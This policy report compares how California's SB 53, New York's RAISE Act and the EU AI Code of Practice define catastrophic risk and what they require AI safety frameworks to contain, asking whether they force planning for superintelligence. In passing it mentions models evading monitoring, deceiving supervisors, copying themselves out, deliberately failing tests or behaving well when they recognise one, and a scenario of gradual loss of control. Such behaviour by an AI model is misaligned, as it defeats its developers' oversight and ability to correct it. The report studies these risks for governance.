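# Do laws that require published AI safety frameworks make developers plan for superintelligence?

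## The laws, and the worry they are meant to answer

An AI safety framework is a document that states how a company assesses and reduces severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. Three legal instruments now build on the practice: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act; and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which commits the developers that sign it to write a framework.

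Some people see these laws as an answer to the complaint that AI companies are heading for superintelligence without a plan. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. The word needs a definition because in September 2026 the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

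### The complaint and the defence

Senior people at the leading developers say that superintelligence is coming. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that early results with reasoning models persuaded him in mid-2023 that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote more urgently in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were becoming able to build their successors. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks that it is starting to happen across the industry and that, if unchecked, it could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results.

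Critics complain that no plan matches these expectations. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. On existential safety, which covers strategy for controlling very advanced AI, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The index concludes that the leading companies "lack credible plans to control" the AI they are racing to build, and that even the top three have no explicit safety strategy. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that reviewers for the previous edition also found no robust strategy at any of the eight companies they looked at. The computer scientist Stuart Russell commented there that he wanted proof that the annual risk of losing control was below one in a hundred million, the standard he cited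 for nuclear reactors. He wrote that the companies admit to figures such as one in ten or one in five.

The institute campaigns as well as grades. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. Russell sits on the 2026 panel. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. A company might therefore get no credit for a good plan it kept private. But the core of the complaint does not depend on the grades, and at least one of the people it concerns, Pachocki, seems to share it. In a reply also titled *An Alien Mind*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises him as expecting recursive self-improvement within a few years and as saying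 that no one is prepared for the consequences.

The opposing argument is that a detailed plan would be premature. Amodei's essay uses this reasoning against calls for a pause. He argued that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception. Studying them to learn how to control stronger systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Applied to planning, this reasoning implies that a company cannot specify safeguards for a kind of system it has never been able to examine.

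Amodei believes that the situation has changed and that researchers can now learn a great deal from current models. But part of the difficulty remains. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent. It has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and she finds it hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a period of months. She still argues that the companies should open their evidence to outsiders.

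If the complaint is right, a legal duty to publish could reveal a hidden plan or force a company to make one. But a law that demanded detail would mostly produce guesswork if the defence is right. The strength of the defence depends on how long the safeguards would take to build compared with how soon the systems arrive.

### From voluntary practice to legal duty

In a safety framework, a developer makes conditional commitments. It defines measurable levels of capability or risk, called risk tiers, attaches safeguards to each tier, and tests its models against them. For example, if tests showed that a model could give real help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon, the framework would require stronger protection against theft and misuse before the developer released the model. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.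 OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

A promise of this sort has limits. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) still had no framework when the reviewers examined them. Companies with a framework could rewrite it, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger points.

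California's legislature acted on the first of these problems. In the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The act therefore requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, defined as the technical and organisational protocols a developer uses to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks.

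SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, calls the new bill much narrower than the old one and "very light-touch". It lists the provisions the legislature had removed to meet opposition, including a requirement for independent audits from 2030. It also says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, but requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

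This history gives some reason to doubt that the law makes developers plan. Legislators took a document that several companies already produced and made it compulsory, without setting a standard for what it should achieve. The duty could easily amount to describing current practice, though the wording of particular clauses may require more.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments with lawmakers. She signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes that version as closer to California's law, with the same language on frameworks but different rules on other matters, such as how quickly developers must report incidents.

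### Who is covered, and since when

The two states use the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue to decide who must write a framework. The EU has no revenue test.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | California statute | New York statute | Voluntary code, and one way to show compliance with binding duties in the EU AI Act |
| **Who must have a framework** | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations |
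| **Key dates** | Signed 29 September 2025 | First signed 19 December 2025; final version signed 27 March 2026 | AI Act duties apply from 2 August 2025; models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 |
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; the Commission can enforce the AI Act duties since 2 August 2026 |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, and California's count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold is a "frontier developer", which in California must publish a short transparency report for each new model but not a framework. Only a "large frontier developer", which is above both thresholds, must publish both. Revenue is measured over the previous calendar year and includes that of affiliated companies. An earlier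 version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

A laboratory could raise billions from investors, work only on superintelligence, and sell nothing until it had built it. Under the revenue test, it would not have to publish a framework in California or New York unless an affiliate had enough revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, began with a plan to make superintelligence its first product. The California legislature recognized a related gap and wrote in the act that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the act's definitions.

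The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A provider may contest that presumption. The duties apply regardless of revenue, but only to companies that place a model on the EU market, so a laboratory that kept its work in-house could stay outside them for some time.

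The Code is voluntary, and a developer that refuses to sign it may show by other means that it complies with the law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code, to evaluate its models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but it still has all of those duties. This matters for planning because the detailed commitments about frameworks are in the Code. A non-signatory must manage its risks and be able to show that it does so, but it has not promised to write the document that the Code describes. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties, a change that Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable.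 What's going to change?* (2026) said made Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a fourth text, a "Super Intelligence" accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to examine here.

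### A test for planning

To say whether a law makes a company plan, one needs some idea of what would count. A documentation duty is a legal duty to describe what a company does now. A planning duty is a legal duty to state what the company will have ready for a future capability, and by when. Much legal text falls somewhere between the two. The following test is this report's own yardstick, and no legislature or regulator has adopted it. It puts five questions to each duty. Does the duty make the developer:

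1. name a capability that its models have not yet reached;
2. attach a date to that capability, or a trigger that will show it is near;
3. state which safeguards must be working by then;
4. assign people and resources to building them;
5. accept a consequence if they are not ready?

Two invented examples show the difference between documenting and planning. A company that only documents might write, "Before each release, we test whether our models can assist in AI research, and a safety committee reviews the results." This may be true and useful to know, but the company could repeat it every year without preparing for anything. A company that plans might write, "By June 2028, when we expect our models to be able to run our research without supervision, a team of forty under our head of security will have built a monitoring system that outside testers have approved. Until that system exists,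 we will not let any model run our research unsupervised." Readers can check in June 2028 whether the company has built the system, and can ask well before then whether the team exists.

The five questions apply to the legal duty. If a company writes the second kind of sentence when the law requires only the first, the company deserves the credit for planning. A duty can pass on some questions and fail on others, and knowing which ones it passes is more informative than a total score. The test does not measure a plan's quality. A foolish plan with a date, a budget and a penalty would pass on all five questions, and a regulator would still have to judge whether the safeguards could work.

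Anthropic's waiting period is a real example of a partial pass. Amodei announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also outlines possible AI legislation. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. The promise concerns the future and has a clear trigger, the end of a training run. But it is not tied to a particular capability, and it does not specify what safeguards should be in place when the two weeks are over or who will build them. Anthropic adopted it voluntarily, "as an experiment", and it includes no penalty for abandoning it.

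## Whether the legal definitions of risk reach superintelligence

A developer's framework has to address only the risks that the law defines, so if the definitions leave out superintelligence, a company can comply fully without mentioning it. The California and New York definitions cover a sudden disaster involving a superintelligent model, but they probably miss a slow loss of human control in which no single disaster occurs. The EU Code explicitly covers this slow loss of control, but it may not cover models that a company uses only in-house.

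### California's definition

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by likelihood, size and cause, and a risk has to qualify on all three. The enacted text is the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

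- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the casualty threshold and one of the listed causes, because the causes only describe the incident from which the deaths or damage must arise. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a plain-language guide, both read it this way. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* instead lists the threshold and the causes as separate alternatives. On its reading, a model that evaded control and hurt nobody would count.

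The act does not define "foreseeable", so a developer might call superintelligence too speculative to foresee. That would be awkward for companies whose own leaders predict it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites OpenAI's goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also cites Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who called letting AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk". A company could still accept that superintelligence is coming but deny that any particular harm from it is foreseeable. That position is harder to refute because nobody has examined such a system.

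"Material" sets no minimum probability, so a risk can be material without being likely. The original New York bill was narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A one-in-ten chance of disaster is not probable in the ordinary sense, but few people would call it immaterial.

The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Deployment means making the model available to third parties, but the other three terms also cover in-house work. This is a strength because a superintelligent model would probably run inside the company first. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

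The property threshold counts the loss of intangible property, but not a fall in the value of a company's shares. If a model copied itself out of the company's servers, the loss of a trade secret worth more than a billion dollars might therefore meet the threshold even if nobody was hurt.

The act does not define "single incident" either. In ordinary use an incident has a beginning and an end, like the release of a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. The phrase probably limits deaths as well as property damage, though a lawyer could argue that it limits only property damage because it comes directly after those words. On that reading, the list of causes attached to the phrase would not limit deaths either. More than 50 deaths from any cause would count, so a model that gave bad medical advice to enough people would pose a catastrophic risk, which the legislature is unlikely to have meant.

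The third cause, evading control, matters most for superintelligence. It requires the model to do something, such as disabling a monitor or copying itself to another company's machines, so it does not cover people willingly handing over their decisions. It also would not apply if a small group used an obedient superintelligence to seize power, because the group would control the model throughout. The group's oversight would probably rule out the second cause as well. In that case, the definition would cover the seizure only if the model also gave expert help with one of the listed weapons.

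A court would have some reason to read "evading" broadly. In its findings, the legislature listed "loss of control" among the dangers that prompted the law, and the act provides that courts should construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A court would find it much harder to read "single incident" so broadly that the phrase set no limit.

The act excludes three kinds of risk. One is risk from information that is already public in much the same form, and this exclusion has little bearing on loss of control. Another is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" could matter more. If the government ran its own superintelligence project, or lawfully used a company's model in one, a developer could leave the risks of that activity out of its framework.

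### New York's version

New York's final text, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition, with the same likelihood standard, thresholds, causes and exclusions. A law-firm comparison, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, confirms this. The points above about "single incident" and "evading" therefore also apply in New York.

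The provisions around the definition differ between New York and California. A New York State Senate release on the original bill quoted a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* about "society losing control over general-purpose AI". The findings in the final text mention only unspecified "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", so a court in New York would have less material for a broad reading than one in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a model that a company built elsewhere and ran only in-house, outside New York.

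New York, however, has made the definition easier to correct. California's Department of Technology reviews only the definitions that determine which models and companies the state's law covers, not the definition of catastrophic risk. The new office that will administer New York's RAISE Act must report annually from January 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the act. If the phrase "single incident" turns out to be a mistake, that office can propose a fix as part of its regular work, but no California agency has that task.

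### The European definition

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty threshold. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, reproduces this definition and builds on it. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

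The EU definition compares a model's capabilities with the most advanced on record, so its threshold rises as the technology improves. A superintelligent model would exceed every recorded capability and so would qualify automatically. California instead uses a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. If automated research led to far more efficient training methods, a company might build a superintelligent model with less computing power than that, and the model would not be a frontier model under state law.

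The Code also requires signatories to consider four specific risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and the autonomous creation of other AI systems among the ways this may happen.

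A separate appendix lists sources of risk, meaning features of a model or its surroundings that could cause one of these harms. They include the degree of human oversight and a model's capabilities to evade that oversight, to "self-replicate, self-improve", and to automate AI research and development. A signatory has to consider whether automated research could lead to a harm, but does not have to treat it as a harm in itself. Under the Code, a systemic risk is worse if it can develop faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, or be impossible to reverse.

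*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says SB 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify and report, while the Code requires companies to assess and mitigate the risk. This slightly understates SB 53, which also lists evading control as a cause of catastrophic risk. But only the Code treats loss of control as a harm in itself, with no minimum number of victims.

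### One scenario under three definitions

Suppose a company lets its models take over most of its AI research. Within six months, the newest models are far more capable than the people who supervise them. Staff approve experiments they no longer understand because the results are good and a rival is close behind. The company then lets the models run its security reviews and, later, its budget. Customers and governments come to rely on the systems for work that no human can check. After two years, people still have the formal authority to switch the models off, but doing so would cause severe economic damage, and nobody knows whether the models would allow it. Humans have lost control without any deaths and without a clear date on which it happened.

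| What happens | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Models do research inside the company | Covered by "development" and "use" | Uncertain, because the duties may start only when a model reaches the EU market |
| Capability rises sharply | Covered only if the new models exceed 10²⁶ training operations | Covered, with self-improvement and automated AI research as listed sources of risk |
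| People hand over control step by step | Probably not covered, because no model "evades" anyone | Covered, because people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" the models |
| There are no deaths and no single disaster | Not covered | Covered, because there is no casualty threshold |

The state definitions cover more than the table suggests because they concern risk, which a developer has to assess before it knows the outcome. When the company hands over its research, it cannot know that the process will end quietly. A model might instead sabotage a power grid in the fourth month, and that possibility fits the definition. A developer that took the risk of sudden sabotage seriously would also do much of the work needed for the gradual scenario, such as testing whether its models deceive their supervisors.

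The state laws do not require any safeguard that only the gradual version calls for, such as a limit on the share of research decisions that a company may delegate, or a rule that a person must understand an experiment before approving it. A developer could leave both out of its framework by arguing that they do nothing to prevent a single disaster.

Under the Code, coverage is doubtful for the first six months, when the company uses the models only internally. Pistillo analyses the wording of the AI Act and shows that it is an open question whether the Act applies to such models. The duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. A recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the Act, adds that the duties do not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect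 people's rights. The Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Pistillo argues that many in-house models nevertheless fall under the Act. A model needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code to do research, so the company has to build it into a larger AI system. The same recital treats a model as being on the market once its provider has built it into the provider's own system and put that system into service. The Act defines putting into service to include a provider's "own use in the Union". The European Commission's guidelines support his argument, because they list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

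A further exemption covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, as protecting a small model that researchers build to study how deception arises but not a system whose work improves the company's products. He admits that the boundary is blurred, since the same discovery can serve both purposes.

Pistillo's reading is plausible and fits the purpose of the Act better than the alternative, but it requires several contestable steps. A company that ran its research models only in the United States could also argue that they were not in use "in the Union". Pistillo answers that sharing the system's output with staff in Europe might be enough. California's law avoids this problem because it names internal use directly. In this scenario, the state laws clearly cover internal use, where control would be lost, but describe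 the harm too narrowly, while the Code describes the harm well but may not apply to internal use before control is lost.

### Extinction and the threshold of 50 deaths

For sudden disasters, the size of the threshold in the state definitions is not a problem. More than 50 deaths is a minimum, so human extinction also meets it. A superintelligent model that helped to release an engineered pandemic would fall within the definition whether the pandemic killed 51 people or eight billion.

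The argument fails for outcomes that are worse in ways other than the number of deaths. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) counts the "durable disempowerment of humanity" as an existential risk, alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. People could permanently lose control of their future without anyone dying. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines catastrophic and existential risks as widespread and hard to reverse, and names loss of control over highly autonomous systems as a principal example. The gradual scenario is among the gravest possible by that definition, but it does not count at all under California's.

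The opposite criticism is that a single threshold gives developers no reason to prepare more as the potential harm grows. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that a threshold of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage is consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's disaster relief plan. The state survives floods and earthquakes and organises the relief. After an AI accident on that scale, investigators could find the cause and the company could correct it. A superintelligent system that had escaped human control might leave nobody able to do either, so its developer would need safeguards that worked the first time.

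The act does not settle whether "material" refers only to a risk's probability or also to its severity. A 1% chance of an incident that kills 51 people amounts to about half an expected death, while a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion amounts to 8,000. If only probability matters, a developer might include the first risk in its framework and leave out the second. If severity also matters, the second risk is far more material.

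Both state laws allow frameworks to use "multiple-tiered thresholds", so a company may set stricter safeguards for more serious dangers. Both legislatures also wrote in their findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But the tiers are optional, and the findings impose no duty.

The Code goes further by requiring signatories to estimate the severity of a harm as well as its probability, and to judge whether the resulting risk is acceptable. It also includes a principle of proportionality, under which graver risks call for closer scrutiny. However, the principle puts particular weight on "the level of detail in documentation and reporting", which can increase without making safeguards stronger.

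### Models that nobody has trained yet

A plan for superintelligence has to cover models that do not exist, and the state definitions fit such models awkwardly. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Taken alone, the past tense leaves out every model still in training. But the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" that much computing power. That would make little sense if a model had to finish training before it counted as a frontier model. The better reading is that the law covers a model once a large enough training run begins. New York's wording is the same.

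A model that a company has designed but not started training does not yet count as a "frontier model", because the intention to use enough computing power counts only once training has started. A large developer that already has frontier models must still publish a framework, but the framework only has to apply to those models, not to a design for 2028.

The definition of catastrophic risk could cover future models indirectly. It refers to a developer's use of "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model", and it does not require the two to be the same. If a company uses its current model to build a successor that later evades control and kills more than 50 people, the use of the current model has arguably contributed to those deaths. On this reading, the developer would have to consider the successor when assessing its current model. This would suit the law's purpose,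 but the interpretation depends heavily on the word "a", and a company that preferred not to plan could reject it in good faith.

The Code makes this kind of inference unnecessary because signatories' frameworks must take into account the models they are developing as well as those they use or sell. Under its precautionary principle, signatories should also extrapolate from current research and development trends when they identify risks. A company whose models were rapidly taking over its research could not easily limit its analysis to what those models can do today.

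The state definitions fail the first question of the planning test because they don't name a capability that models have yet to reach. They list harms and leave each company to work out which capabilities would lead to them. The Code does name self-improvement and automated AI research, so a signatory must at least consider both as possible sources of risk.

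## What California and New York require a framework to say

The state definitions of risk do not name any future capability, but a law could still make a company plan by specifying what its framework must contain. SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same ten subjects, and most concern methods, such as how a company tests its models and who reviews the results. Capability thresholds come closest to planning, because a useful threshold usually describes something the company's models cannot yet do. Neither law requires the company to say when it expects that capability or which safeguards it will have ready.

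### The ten subjects in SB 53

California law requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches all of the following", and lists ten subjects. The table applies the first four questions of the planning test to each subject. "Partly" means that a natural description of the subject would touch on the question, but a company could comply without answering it.

| The framework must describe the developer's approach to | Names a future capability? | Gives a date or trigger? | States the safeguards needed by then? | Assigns people and resources? |
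|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using national and international standards and industry best practices | No | No | No | No |
| Setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Applying mitigations based on those assessments | No | No | Partly | No |
| Reviewing assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | No | No | Partly | No |
| Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | No | No | No | No |
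| Revisiting and updating the framework | No | Partly | No | No |
| Securing unreleased models against theft or tampering | No | No | No | No |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | No | No | Partly | No |
| Making sure that staff carry out these processes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Assessing and managing risk from internal use | Partly | No | Partly | No |

None of the subjects a framework must cover fully requires a developer to plan for superintelligence, mainly because the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. A company that decides to do without outside testing still has an approach to it. Likewise, if an international body published a standard for preparing for superintelligence, a developer would have to describe how it approached such standards, but it could say that it had not adopted this one.

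The item on thresholds covers those "used by" the developer to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the act, a threshold can describe a future capability or one that the company's models reached last year. The act adds that thresholds "may" have several tiers, so a company can also use a single one. Crossing a threshold shows that a model already has a capability, but a plan needs a sign that the capability is near. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build and a test in March shows that the newest model already needs it, the company must either hold the model back for 18 months or use it without the safeguard, and the act does not say which.

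The item on mitigations follows the same order, in which a developer assesses a model and then applies mitigations "based on the results". Many companies would respond by listing the safeguards for each threshold, which would be a real step towards planning. But a company could also write that it will choose suitable safeguards once it has seen the results.

The review item also covers the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but the act does not define "extensively". The act requires the company to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, but does not specify what happens if the review finds them inadequate.

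The security item covers models that the company has not yet released, but it only requires the company to describe its existing practices for protecting them. The incident item requires the company to say how it would respond to critical safety incidents that have not happened yet. These include a loss of control that injures someone and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. This contingency planning could be valuable, but the company can base it entirely on the models it has now.

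The act's only requirement about people and resources is for "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the other processes. A company could probably comply by naming a responsible executive. It does not have to say whether anyone works on safeguards for future models, or how many people do.

A developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework, so whatever it writes becomes binding. This gives a cautious company a reason to avoid dated promises. It can face a penalty if it promises a working monitoring system by a certain month and misses the deadline, but it is much harder to prove that a company has broken a promise to continually improve its monitoring.

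### The case for a broader reading

A lawyer arguing that SB 53 contains a planning duty would combine its items on thresholds, updating and internal use. A threshold helps only if a company sets it before its models reach it. Once the models have passed every threshold in the framework, the company needs new ones to separate safer models from more dangerous ones. On this reading, the duty to describe thresholds requires a company to keep naming the next dangerous capability.

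The item on updates covers "any criteria that trigger updates". If a company expects its models to take over its research, that change is an obvious criterion to include. The item on internal use includes the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A company whose models already do much of its research can hardly explain how it manages that risk without discussing models more capable than the staff who supervise them.

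The lawyer could also point to the rule against materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule if its framework presented today's safeguards as sufficient while its executives expected them to fail within a year. But the act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

This reading is persuasive on the first question of the test, because it is hard to write an honest and useful answer about thresholds without naming at least one capability beyond those of current models. But that capability could be only slightly more advanced, such as somewhat better help with a cyberattack, and nothing like superintelligence. The reading is weaker on triggers, because "any criteria" leaves a company free to have none. It offers almost nothing on safeguards or staffing for a future capability.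 Even a court that interpreted the act generously would find no wording from which to derive a deadline.

### Reviews, changes and new models

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The company decides what is appropriate, so it can complete the review and change nothing. A year is also a long time for a company that expects its models to start building their successors. The act does not require an earlier review when a model crosses a threshold, unless the company's own criteria call for one.

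If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. The act does not specify whether the old version binds the company in the meantime. No one has to approve the justification, so a company could write that competitors had dropped the same safeguard.

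The 30-day rule in SB 53 would be more useful if frameworks contained plans with dates, which the law does not require. A company that postponed a promised safeguard from June to December would probably have made a material change, so it would have to publish the delay and give a reason. Outsiders could then track how far the company had fallen behind its plan.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must state basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer can include the report in a system card, the technical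 document that companies already publish with a new model.

These reports describe work the company has finished on a model it is about to release, and do not cover the next model. A model that stays in-house does not need a report, because the company has not deployed it. For internal use, a large developer instead sends confidential summaries of its risk assessments to a state office.

### A framework in ten sentences

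The following invented framework deals with all ten subjects in order and says nothing about superintelligence:

> We consult national and international standards and adopt those that suit our products. We test whether each model can evade our monitoring, carry out a major cyberattack or help a novice make a biological weapon, and we class it as high-risk if it completes more than half of the tasks in any test. We add safeguards to high-risk models in proportion to the results. A committee reviews the results and the safeguards before we release a model or use it widely in-house. We hire outside testers when the committee thinks they would help. We review this document every January, and we treat a model as substantially modified if retraining moves it into the high-risk class. We encrypt unreleased models and limit which staff can access them. Staff report incidents to our security desk,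 which investigates them and informs the authorities. Our chief risk officer checks that teams follow these steps. We test the models we use in-house in the same way, and we record their actions to detect attempts to avoid oversight.

California's attorney general might object that some of these sentences, especially the one about safeguards, are too vague to describe anything. But the text arguably meets the wording of the act, and a few more details would answer most objections. The company could publish the text in 2026 and leave it unchanged while its models went from assisting its researchers to replacing them. All the tests in the second sentence concern dangers that companies already look for.

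The tests might also stop working, because a model far more capable than its testers could fail on purpose, or behave well because it recognised the test. The framework would still be accurate, since the developer would still be running the tests. SB 53 does not require developers to state the capability level at which they expect their methods to become unreliable, or what they would use instead.

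### New York's wording and its rulemaking power

The final text from the New York State Senate lists the same ten subjects as California's law, almost word for word, and has the same rules on yearly reviews, published changes and reports for new models. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it.

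The words "in detail" should rule out the ten-sentence framework. A developer would have to explain its tests and safeguards more fully, and a bare statement that a committee reviews the results would probably fail. The change from "approaches" to "handles" is less helpful for planning, because a company can have an approach to a problem it expects in three years but handles problems it has now. New York is therefore likely to get a fuller account of current practice, but no stronger duty to plan ahead.

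New York's act also allows a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations to implement it. The office may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. The act's examples include having developers send their frameworks to the office. They also include "sharing plans and protocols", a phrase punctuated so loosely that it could mean plans for sharing information after an incident or, more broadly, developers sharing their plans.

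The office could plausibly use this power to create a limited planning duty. It might require each large developer to publish the capabilities it expects within two years, the safeguards it thinks they will need, the date it intends to have each safeguard working, and the number of people building them. All of this is information, so the rule would be a reporting or publication requirement. It would satisfy the first four questions of the planning test without new legislation. A rule that ordered a developer to finish the safeguards, or to stop work if they were late, would be much harder to defend, because the power covers information.

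New York's act might also let the state ask developers about future models, through a required disclosure statement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The items that the act lists for the statement are administrative, including the company's addresses, its major owners and three contact people, but the act also says that the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The office could try to use that wording to add questions about future models, but a developer would have a good argument that the list shows what kind of information the legislature had in mind.

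The office has reason to be cautious, because a new planning rule would give federal agencies more to attack in any challenge to New York's law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and names the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. California has no equivalent power to add subjects to the frameworks. SB 53 only allows its Office of Emergency Services to adopt regulations recognising federal rules on incident reporting.

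### What the earlier drafts required

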